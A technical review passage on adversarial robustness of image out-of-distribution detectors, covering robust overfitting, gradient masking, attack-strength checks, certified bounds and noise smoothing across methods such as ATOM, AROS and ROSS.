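*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to react to a specific trigger. A single attack step produces a narrow range of perturbations, and the network can learn to recognise these without becoming robust to others. In the paper's tests, an L2 penalty on the weights did not prevent the collapse, and limiting the size of the weights helped inconsistently.

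### What overfitting would look like in a detector

A detector could memorise individual training outliers and the perturbations around them. It could also learn features that work for every image from the training source, such as a web collection or a set of food photographs, but not for outliers from elsewhere. Or it could learn to resist the attack used in training without resisting other attacks within the same budget. Each would leave a different pattern as training continues:

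| Overfitting to | Attacked training outliers | Attacked held-out outliers from the same source | Attacked outliers from new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual outliers | improve | worsen | worsen |
| The outlier source | improve | improve | worsen |
| The training attack | improve under that attack, worsen under a stronger one | same pattern | same pattern |

Showing overfitting requires results on new data to get worse while those on the training data improve. A gap between datasets is not enough, since some outliers are harder to detect from the start.

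Even if robust AUROC falls during training, the cause may not be robust overfitting. *Average of Pruning* (2023) tracked the AUROC of ordinary detectors during training, without any attack. It rose at first, then fell while the classifier's test error was still improving, and later swung widely while accuracy stayed stable. An adversarially trained detector could likewise lose AUROC under attack because it had become worse at separating clean in-distribution images from clean outliers.

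### The evidence from existing detectors

There seems to be no published curve of robust AUROC by epoch for a detector trained on attacked outliers, nor a comparison of its performance on training outliers, held-out outliers and new datasets during training. Whether such detectors overfit as robust classifiers do is therefore unknown. The classifier results are a good reason to check, but they may not carry over, because the outlier part of the loss has a different target and often uses far more images.

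ATOM shows how large that difference can be. For CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues selected 100,000 outliers from a pool of 79 million images in each of 100 epochs, making 10 million selections in all. Even if every selection came from the same quarter of the pool, the network would train on each image in that quarter only 0.5 times on average, compared with 100 times for each CIFAR-10 image. ATOM therefore has little opportunity to memorise individual outliers, but it could still overfit to the pool as a whole, to the training attack or to the ID images.

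With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, ATOM was less robust on new datasets than on held-out images from its pool. This could be a sign of overfitting to that pool, but Chen and colleagues measured the gap only after training ended, so it is unknown whether the gap grew during training. For the version without mining, they plotted outlier scores every ten epochs, and the scores for images from the pool kept rising toward 1. The plots don't include attacked images or other datasets.

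Their comparison also included ROWL, which was trained on a much smaller set of 5,000 outliers for CIFAR-10. ROWL accepted 25% of clean test outliers and 99.98% of attacked ones, while a detector adversarially trained on 100,000 random outliers per epoch accepted 2.65% and 44.31%. Memorisation of the training outliers could explain ROWL's worse results, but ROWL was also trained on attacked ID images and gives only a yes-or-no answer. It rejected 1% of ID images, against 5% for the other detectors, which makes it more likely to accept outliers.

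ATD has some protection against overfitting, though apparently by accident. Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained it for 20 epochs and chose the best discriminator using images of house numbers as validation outliers. They took this method from OpenGAN, an earlier detector that uses it because training with a generator is unstable. The published results are for the chosen discriminator, so it is unclear from them whether later ones were worse.

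Twenty epochs of training may still be enough to cause overfitting. In Rice and colleagues' experiment on house-number images with L2 attacks, robust error was already rising after the ninth epoch. Stopping ATD's training early would also not undo any overfitting in the HAT classifier that supplies its features.

When a detector is trained on a fixed outlier set, a large drop in performance under attack can have causes other than overfitting to the source of the outliers. Mirzaei and colleagues trained a detector with ImageNet photographs as outliers, and its AUROC on brain MRI scans fell from 0.693 on clean images to 0.000 under attack. The detector may have overfit to the photographs, or it may have learned too little about scans from them, however long it trained. Testing the detector on attacked ImageNet photographs held out of training would help separate the two explanations.

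There is slightly more evidence about overfitting to the attack. ATOM was trained against five-step PGD, yet raising the test attack from 40 steps to 100, with restarts, lowered its AUROC only modestly, rather than causing the sudden failure seen with FGSM training.

*GAT* (2019) gives a reason not to assume that detectors behave like classifiers. Its method trains a separate detector for each class, using attacked images from the other classes much as outlier training uses attacked outliers. Training with the PGD step size used for a well-known robust CIFAR-10 classifier did not make these detectors robust. With a suitable training attack, they withstood much stronger attacks.

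### Flattening the loss

If a sharp loss landscape causes robust overfitting, making it flatter might help a detector. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* applies this idea in a method called SaGD. Before each update, SaGD moves the network's weights $\theta$ a short distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss most, and uses the gradient at that point for the actual update. In ordinary flat space the two steps are

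$$\theta^*=\theta+\rho\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla L(\theta)\rVert},\qquad \theta'=\theta-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta^*),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. This favours weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. SaGD uses a version for curved spaces, because it represents images in two geometries, one on a sphere and one in hyperbolic space. An image's outlier score is its distance from one of its nearest neighbours among the training images. SaGD trains on ID images altered by the Jitter attack and uses no training outliers, so it can provide evidence about overfitting to an attack but not to outliers.

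The paper tested each part separately, on the two-geometry network and on a simpler one that uses only the sphere. These are the FPR and AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the ID data, averaged over clean images and five attacks:

| Training | Sphere only | Two geometries |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 65.18% / 0.784 | 69.08% / 0.795 |
| Clean images, flattened loss | 70.41% / 0.790 | 73.35% / 0.804 |
| Jitter | 57.54% / 0.870 | 32.35% / 0.945 |
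| Jitter, flattened loss | 47.89% / 0.914 | 27.68% / 0.948 |

Flattening lowered the FPR by ten and five points when training included attacks, but raised it by about five and four points when training did not include them. This fits the idea that flattening corrects a problem that adversarial training creates. The results do not show that the problem was overfitting, because they come from the end of training. Most of the improvement on the two-geometry network came from Jitter training itself.

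The paper then kept the flattening and changed the training attack. FAB and CW, two of the alternatives, look for small changes that alter the predicted label. The AUROCs were:

| Training attack | Clean | PGD | Jitter | FAB | FGSM | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.603 | 0.754 | 0.610 | 0.777 | 0.952 | 0.604 |
| FGSM | 0.522 | 0.855 | 0.503 | 0.511 | 0.912 | 0.522 |
| FAB | 0.613 | 0.911 | 0.517 | 0.912 | 0.612 | 0.910 |
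| CW | 0.917 | 0.839 | 0.884 | 0.838 | 0.854 | 0.908 |
| Jitter | 0.958 | 0.947 | 0.951 | 0.947 | 0.930 | 0.958 |

The network trained on FGSM had an AUROC of 0.912 under FGSM but about 0.5 under Jitter, FAB and CW. This looks like severe overfitting to the attack, but the network was also close to chance on clean images. FGSM also raised the AUROC of the PGD-trained network from 0.603 to 0.952. An attack meant to harm a detector should never improve it this much, since it could leave the images unchanged.

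The likely reason is that these standard toolbox attacks target the classifier's label, not the nearest-neighbour distance that the detector uses. Training on attacked images may also have made the network more familiar with them than with clean images, which would be a form of overfitting to the attack. The paper reports signs of overfitting in the PGD-trained network's scores under FAB. But the table doesn't measure how robust any of these detectors is to an attack on its own score.

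The same caveat applies to SaGD's good results against attacks it wasn't trained on. The Jitter-trained network kept an AUROC of at least 0.930 under all five attacks, and 0.930 under AutoAttack, which combines several attacks. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, the five attacks barely changed its AUROC, which was 0.873 on clean images and between 0.868 and 0.882 under attack. But on CIFAR-10, doubling the PGD budget to 16/255 doubled the FPR and reduced the AUROC by about 7%.

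### An experiment to separate the explanations

A suitable experiment could use ATOM's network and objective without mining, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. Training would last 200 epochs at 8/255, with Rice and colleagues' learning-rate cuts. Four versions would each process 100,000 outliers per epoch:

| Version | Training outliers | Training attack |
|---|---|---|
| Small fixed set | the same 5,000, repeated | five-step PGD |
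| Large fixed set | the same 100,000 | five-step PGD |
| Fresh outliers | 100,000 new ones each epoch | five-step PGD |
| Fresh outliers, one step | 100,000 new ones each epoch | FGSM |

Every five epochs, the researchers would measure AUROC on training outliers, held-out outliers from the same source, and new near-OOD and far-OOD datasets. They would test each group without an attack, under the training attack, and under a 100-step attack on the detector's own score.

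If the network memorises individual outliers, robustness on held-out outliers should fall late in training with the small fixed set, but not with fresh outliers. If it overfits to the outlier source, robustness on new datasets should fall even with fresh outliers, while robustness on held-out outliers keeps improving. Repeating the experiment with another source would show whether this decline depends on the source used. If the network trained with FGSM overfits to that attack, the 100-step attack should start to succeed on its training outliers while FGSM still fails.

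Two checks would rule out other causes. Comparing the clean and attacked AUROCs at each epoch would show whether the detector had become easier to fool or merely worse at separating clean images. The second check is to calculate AUROC with ID training images in place of ID test images, because every version reuses the same 50,000 ID images. If the decline disappears, the network has probably overfitted to the ID images and not to the outliers.

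Each version would need several runs because AUROC can swing from epoch to epoch. ATOM took 21 hours to train for 100 epochs, so three runs of each version would take roughly 500 hours on one GPU of the kind Chen and colleagues used, plus the time to run the attacks in testing.

The results would also show which validation outliers to use for early stopping. Held-out images from the training source can reveal whether a network is memorising individual outliers, but not whether it is overfitting to the source. Detecting overfitting to the source requires validation outliers from another dataset, as ATD uses, and the final test then needs datasets that were not used to choose the epoch.

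## How can real transfer be told from an attack that was too weak?

An AUROC measured under attack shows only what that attack achieved, and the worst case may be lower. If the attack fails for technical reasons, the detector's robustness will seem to carry over to a new budget, norm or dataset even if it does not. An attack can fail because it optimizes the wrong objective, stops too soon or follows useless gradients.

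### An attack on the wrong target

OSAD (open-set adversarial defence) adds denoising layers to a classifier and trains it to reconstruct clean images from attacked ones. In the re-test described earlier, its detection AUROC was 0.827 on clean images and 0.813 under a label attack, the kind used in its original evaluation, so that attack hardly affected detection. An attack on the detector lowered AUROC to 0.544. Both attacks changed only ID images. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked the detector with both ID and OOD images, AUROC fell to 0.251.

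The label attack has so little effect because it only has to cause a wrong label. If the attack makes the classifier confidently label a horse as a truck, the high confidence still makes the image look in-distribution. ATD's AUROC was likewise higher under the label attack (0.918) than under the direct one (0.837).

Label attacks remain common in tests of detectors. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) distinguish the two kinds of attack, then test 16 detectors under attacks on the classifier. This shows whether a detector notices attacked images, but gives little evidence of how well its own score withstands an attack. Their roadmap for future evaluations puts attacks adapted to the defence at the last level, and they do not consider withstanding these the ultimate goal for OOD detectors. But for a detector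 meant to be robust, such attacks are the most informative test.

### Gradients that lead nowhere

Even an attack on the right score can fail if the defence makes its gradients useless. This is gradient masking, and it can happen by accident. Suppose a detector turns a raw score $u$ into a probability with the logistic function,

$$s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}},\qquad \frac{ds}{du}=s(1-s).$$

At $u=20$ the probability is 0.999999998, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to exactly 1. The computed gradient is then zero, so PGD doesn't change the input however many steps it takes. Attacking $u$ directly avoids this problem. Lowering $u$ also lowers the outlier score $s$, so the detector was never robust.

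A defence can also mask gradients through random noise, a long numerical calculation or a step that has no derivative. The remedy depends on the cause, so no single check is enough.

### The standard checks

The easiest check is to give the attack more steps and more random starting points. If AUROC keeps falling, the earlier attack was too weak. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tried between 1 and 100 steps and found that 10 were enough for HAT and OSAD but that ATD needed 50. Lyons Keenan and colleagues found that the attack on HALO stopped getting stronger at around 40 steps. But more steps do not help where the gradient is zero or wrong, so AUROC can level off even when the attack is too weak.

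AutoAttack guards against this because one of its attacks, Square Attack, needs no gradients. Azizmalayeri and colleagues compared it with PGD on ATD at 8/255:

| ID data | Attack | ID attacked | OOD attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 100 steps | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 0.834 | 0.861 | 0.688 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD, 100 steps | 0.734 | 0.739 | 0.553 |
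| CIFAR-100 | AutoAttack | 0.729 | 0.737 | 0.545 |

The largest difference is 0.008, so PGD probably didn't miss an easy way to fool ATD. The later tests of ATOM gave very different results at the same budget, partly because the training set-up and test data had changed.

A transferred attack uses perturbations made for another model, so it should normally do less damage than an attack made directly against the target. If it does more, the direct attack was too weak. Azizmalayeri and colleagues transferred perturbations from seven other detectors to ATD. With both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs attacked, the most damaging perturbations, from the HAT model that supplies ATD's features, lowered the AUROC only to 0.865, compared with 0.693 for the direct attack. The direct attack did more damage, as expected, but the test was mild because the transferred perturbations came from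 FGSM, a one-step attack. Lyons Keenan and colleagues exchanged attacked images between HALO and ATD, and also adapted Square Attack to target HALO.

Another check is to raise the budget until the attack has to succeed. At an L-infinity budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey, so the best attack can bring AUROC down to 0.5 or lower if it may change both ID and OOD images. At a budget of 1, it can replace each OOD image with the ID image that has the lowest outlier score, which brings AUROC almost to zero even if the ID images stay clean. If a detector still scores above these limits, the attack has failed to find perturbations that the budget allows. These budgets are far too large for a security test, but they are useful for finding faults in the attack.

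The most demanding check is an attack designed for the particular defence. For example, if one component has no usable gradient, the attacker can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which replaces that component with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient but still tests the result on the real detector. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, lists the AutoAttack result next to the best result known from any attack. For the MeanSparse method, accuracy is 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack that uses BPDA. The gap is small here, but it shows that even a strong standard attack can miss some of a model's weaknesses.

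*Auto-ART* (2026) automates some of this work by combining three warning signs, including a discrepancy between attacks with and without access to the model's internals. It detected gradient masking in 92% of the configurations it flagged. Testing in several norms also revealed a worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points that single-norm results did not show.

### AROS, the widest transfer reported

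AROS, the detector from *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, has the strongest published results on near-OOD data and on budgets larger than the usual one. It needs no outlier images. Training has three stages:

1. A classifier trains on ID images attacked with ten-step PGD. Without its last layer, it becomes the backbone that turns each image into a list of features.
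2. For each class, the method fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the features of the ID images. It then draws random points from this distribution and keeps the improbable ones as fake outliers.
3. A neural differential equation and a final two-class layer learn to separate the real features from the fake ones.

The differential equation treats an image's features as the starting point $z(0)$ of a path,

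$$\frac{dz}{dt}=h(z),$$

where $h$ is a small learned network, and follows the path until $t=5$. A point where $h(z)=0$ is an equilibrium. It is stable if nearby paths stay close to it, and asymptotically stable if they also converge to it. Training tries to give ID and OOD features separate stable equilibria, so that a slightly perturbed image ends up where the clean one would. To do so, it adds a stability loss that keeps $h$ small at the training features and shapes its matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian. If each diagonal entry is negative and outweighs the other entries in its row, every eigenvalue has a negative real part, which makes the equilibrium stable. The final layer has orthogonal weights, which are meant to keep the two equilibria far apart.

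The next table gives AROS's AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data. The direct attacks change both.

| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Clean | 0.882 |
| PGD, L-infinity 2/255 | 0.855 |
| PGD, L-infinity 4/255 | 0.831 |
| PGD, L-infinity 8/255 | 0.801 |
| PGD, L-infinity 16/255 | 0.703 |
| PGD, L2 128/255 | 0.816 |
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 0.789 |
| Adaptive AutoAttack, 8/255 | 0.764 |
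| Three transferred attacks, 16/255 | 0.823–0.847 |

RODEO, the next best detector in the comparison, scored 0.378 under PGD at 8/255. AROS leads mainly because the attack changes its scores so little. The two-sided attack at 8/255 lowers AROS's separation by 0.34, using the same measure as earlier for ATD, and lowers ATD's by more than 1.2 on the same pair of datasets. Raising the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowers AROS's separation by a further 0.31, so it does not collapse suddenly.

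Several checks support these figures. The PGD attack used 1,000 steps and ten random starts, and AutoAttack lowered the AUROC by only another 0.012. The transferred attacks did less damage than the direct attack at the same budget on all nine dataset pairs tested. They were still strong enough to reduce the AUROC of DHM, a detector without adversarial training, from 1.000 to between 0.601 and 0.729.

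The checks are weaker than their names suggest, though. Adaptive AutoAttack adapts its starting directions and gives more effort to images that are easier to fool, but it was not designed to get around a differential equation. The AutoAttack test also left out the attacks based on the difference of logits ratio (DLR), legitimately, because these need more than two classes. But DLR is useful when a network's probabilities are so extreme that their gradients vanish, because it divides one difference between raw scores by another. With two classes, an attack on the plain difference between the raw scores would have covered that case.

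The L2 result adds little, since an L2 budget of 128/255 is usually a milder test than an L-infinity budget of 8/255. For the larger ImageNet photographs, the paper used 64/255 in L2 and 4/255 in L-infinity, and the two attacks did almost equal damage. With textures as the OOD data, AUROC fell from 0.783 to 0.705 under L2 and to 0.692 under L-infinity. For a linear score with equal weights, such similar damage would require the score to depend on only a few hundred of the 150,528 pixel values in an ImageNet photograph at the usual size. Networks are not linear, but the L-infinity attack may well have done less damage than its budget allowed.

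### Where does AROS's robustness come from?

The ablation replaced one part of AROS at a time. These are the AUROCs for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, with PGD at 8/255:

| Version | Clean | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Full AROS | 0.882 | 0.801 |
| Ordinary classification loss instead of the stability loss | 0.814 | 0.176 |
| Backbone trained without attacks | 0.901 | 0.567 |
| Ordinary final layer | 0.856 | 0.673 |
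| Random noise instead of the fake outliers | 0.853 | 0.765 |
| Food photographs added as outliers | 0.904 | 0.816 |

Nearly all the robustness depends on the stability loss. The adversarially trained backbone, the fake outliers and the differential equation together reach an AUROC of only 0.176 without it, while adding it gives 0.567 even when the backbone was trained without attacked images. In the same paper, standard scores computed from an ordinarily trained classifier have AUROCs of at most 0.043 under this attack.

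This is the result one would hope for if the theory works as intended. It is still surprising, because an attack at 8/255 can change an ordinary network's features drastically, and the stability training uses only clean features and fake outliers. The differential equation would have to undo large changes that were absent from its training. Stability guarantees recovery only from some range of disturbances around an equilibrium, and that range may be tiny compared with the changes an attack on the pixels can cause.

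A one-dimensional example shows how stability could hide a weakness instead. The equation $dz/dt=z-z^3$ has stable equilibria at −1, which stands for ID here, and at 1, which stands for OOD. After five units of time, a feature that starts at 0.3 ends at 0.9998, and one that starts at 0.2 ends at 0.9995, so moving the feature by 0.1 barely changes the output. But a feature that starts at −0.1 ends at −0.998, so moving it by 0.4 reverses the decision. At 0.3 the output changes only 0.0017 times as fast as the input, so the gradient there gives an attacker little sign that a larger move would succeed.

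In this example the equation cannot improve AUROC, because AUROC depends only on the order of the points, and paths in one dimension never cross. Any apparent gain under attack would have to come from a weaker attack. Real features have hundreds of dimensions, where the equation can rearrange points and might truly improve robustness, but the flattening can happen there too. A small gradient does not stop PGD, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry, but errors in the numerical solution can change the sign of an entry close to zero.

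AROS borrows its stability terms from SODEF, a classifier defence that also passes features through a stable differential equation. *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients* (2020) had already suggested that the robustness of stabilised equations might come from obfuscated gradients. The SODEF paper, *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021), acknowledges that such equations may mask gradients and that transferred attacks may weaken the defence. It also reports that SODEF did better under a transferred attack than other differential-equation models did under direct attacks.

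*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) independently re-tested SODEF on top of a classifier trained with TRADES, with less favourable results. It attacked the TRADES classifier alone, using 100 steps and several loss functions, and gave the resulting images to the combined system. The combined system was less robust than the TRADES classifier alone, so the added equation had made the direct attack harder without making the system safer.

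The AROS paper also tested SODEF as an outlier detector. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, SODEF had AUROCs between 0.577 and 0.653 under attack, depending on the detection score used, while an ordinary adversarially trained classifier had between 0.160 and 0.278. If masked gradients explain SODEF's advantage as a classifier, they could also explain its advantage as a detector, and AROS's advantage too.

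The same kind of re-test would be easy to run on AROS. The version without the stability loss has the same backbone, and PGD reduces its AUROC to 0.176. The test would run the full detector on the images from that attack. If its AUROC stayed near 0.8, the case for real robustness would be much stronger. If it fell well below that, the direct attack was too weak. The published transfer tests are weaker evidence because they do not use AROS's own backbone as the source. Apparently no independent group has re-tested AROS.

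The paper also contains errors that make its results harder to interpret. Its pseudocode gives a training budget of 4/255 for small images and 8/255 for large ones, the reverse of the test budgets in the main text, so the 16/255 test on CIFAR-10 could be at two or four times the training budget. As printed, one term of the stability loss rewards positive diagonal entries, which would make the equilibria unstable. The text describes the opposite, so this is probably a misprint. Finally, one row of the backbone ablation matches a row of the ablation on the fake-outlier threshold in 17 of 18 figures, which can hardly be a coincidence.

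AROS may still be robust, but its AUROCs under attack are best treated as upper limits, and its result at 16/255 does not yet establish transfer to a larger budget.

### Certificates

A certificate removes the dependence on the attacker's skill. The upper limit that GOOD and ProoD compute for the network's confidence in the L-infinity ball around an OOD image is equivalent to a lower limit $\underline{s}(x)$ on the image's outlier score. It gives a guaranteed AUROC,

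$$P\big(\underline{s}(x_{\text{out}})>s(x_{\text{in}})\big),$$

for a random OOD image and a random clean ID image. For the same detector, images and threat model,

$$\text{guaranteed AUROC}\;\le\;\text{true worst case}\;\le\;\text{AUROC under an attack}.$$

We know the detector's robustness almost exactly if the two outer figures are close together. A wide gap means that either the attack is weak or the certificate is loose.

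Interval bound propagation, the technique behind GOOD, gives loose bounds because it does not track how quantities depend on one another. Suppose two units of a network each copy the same pixel value, and a third subtracts one copy from the other. The difference is always zero, but if the pixel value can vary by ±0.01, the method gives each copy that range and the difference a range of ±0.02. Such errors can build up from layer to layer, so training has to produce a network that keeps them small. This restricts the network, and Azizmalayeri and colleagues say that certified detectors are not optimised only for resistance to attacks, which helps explain why they cannot yet compete at 8/255.

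The certified limits on confidence apply to unseen outliers too, but not to perturbations outside the certified ball. For example, a certificate with an L-infinity radius of 0.01 (about 2.6/255) covers every L2 change of up to 0.01, but an L2 attacker with a budget of 0.5 could change a single pixel value by 50 times the certified amount. We can't tell from the certificate whether confidence would rise gradually beyond that radius or jump at once.

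Rotations and shifts also usually fall outside the ball, which is consistent with GOOD's poor results on geometrically altered house numbers in Yoon and colleagues' tests. An upper limit on an outlier's confidence doesn't protect ID images either, because a certificate for those would need a lower limit.

### Smoothing a score with random noise

Noise offers a way to make an existing classifier's outlier score harder to attack without retraining. ROSS, the detector from Stoica and colleagues, makes 25 copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each and computes an ordinary detection score for every copy. It then takes the median $m$ of the scores and their typical distance from it, the median absolute deviation $v$. In this method a *high* score means ID:

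$$S=\min(c,m)+\max(0,m-c)\Big(1+\frac{0.05}{v}\Big).$$

The threshold $c$ is set so that 95% of held-out ID images have a higher median. Images with a median above $c$ get a bonus if their scores hardly change under noise, the idea being that a network's scores are steadier around familiar images than around outliers. With $c=0.6$ and $m=0.8$, an image with $v=0.01$ scores 1.8 and one with $v=0.1$ scores 0.9.

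The next table compares fDBD, a score based on distance to the classifier's decision boundaries, with and without ROSS. The figures are AUROCs averaged over several OOD datasets.

| ID data | Images attacked | Detector | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | OOD | fDBD | 0.695 | 0.435 | 0.179 |
| CIFAR-10 | OOD | ROSS | 0.810 | 0.746 | 0.588 |
| CIFAR-10 | ID | fDBD | 0.762 | 0.589 | 0.355 |
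| CIFAR-10 | ID | ROSS | 0.810 | 0.743 | 0.591 |
| CIFAR-100 | OOD | fDBD | 0.512 | 0.304 | 0.110 |
| CIFAR-100 | OOD | ROSS | 0.654 | 0.585 | 0.447 |
| CIFAR-100 | ID | fDBD | 0.547 | 0.329 | 0.110 |
| CIFAR-100 | ID | ROSS | 0.645 | 0.571 | 0.426 |

ROSS is about equally robust to attacks on ID and OOD images, whereas other detectors that use perturbations, such as PRO, tend to resist one better than the other. But at 8/255, ROSS is only slightly better than chance on CIFAR-10 and worse than chance on CIFAR-100. Stoica and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may still require adversarially trained detectors.

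More noise improves robustness up to a point but makes clean detection worse. With GEN, another base score, the CIFAR-10 results were:

| Noise (standard deviation) | Clean | OOD attacked, 4/255 | OOD attacked, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.912 | 0.557 | 0.189 |
| 0.05 | 0.896 | 0.667 | 0.439 |
| 0.1 | 0.847 | 0.716 | 0.543 |
| 0.25 | 0.588 | 0.572 | 0.505 |

With the most noise, the attack changes little because the detector can hardly separate the clean images to begin with.

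These attacks followed the gradient of the base score, without ROSS's noise, median or stability bonus, and Stoica and colleagues then measured ROSS on the resulting images. At a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise typically changes a pixel value by more than an attack at 8/255 is allowed to, so it may disrupt a perturbation designed for the noiseless image. An attacker who knows about the noise would use expectation over transformation (EOT), which looks for a perturbation that still works on average after the noise is added.

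Stoica and colleagues tried EOT against ROSS, with five noisy copies and a budget of 4/255. This attack was weaker than the one on the base score and left AUROC about three points higher. They argue that the gradient of the base score is more precise, and cite earlier work in which EOT had no advantage unless the noise was several times stronger. But an attacker who knows the whole defence can also use the simpler attack, so a weaker result means that the search was poor. The median may be partly responsible, since its gradient depends on only one of the five copies. A better test would average the base score's gradient over a hundred noisy copies, at 8/255 as well as 4/255.

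Accounting for a defence's randomness can make an attack stronger. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tested another defence, a detector that shifts its input at random. The attack averaged the gradient over ten shifts and used BPDA for steps without a useful gradient. At 8/255, it was mostly 5 to 10 points stronger than ordinary PGD, though slightly weaker on one of the three datasets. Under this attack, the detector's AUROCs were 0.671, 0.625 and 0.554.

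Smoothing can also provide a certificate, although ROSS does not use one. If an attacker moves an image by an L2 distance $r$, its median score under Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ must stay between the $\Phi(-r/\sigma)$ and $\Phi(r/\sigma)$ quantiles of the original image's noisy scores. With $\sigma=0.1$ and $r=0.05$, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles, which could be a useful limit.

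The limit quickly becomes too loose to be useful as L-infinity attacks get larger. Changing every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by 1/255 gives an L2 length of 0.22, which widens the range to roughly the 1st to 99th percentiles. At 8/255 the length is more than 17 times $\sigma$, and the certificate rules out almost no score. The only evidence for ROSS's robustness at the usual budget therefore comes from attacks that, with one small exception, did not account for the noise.
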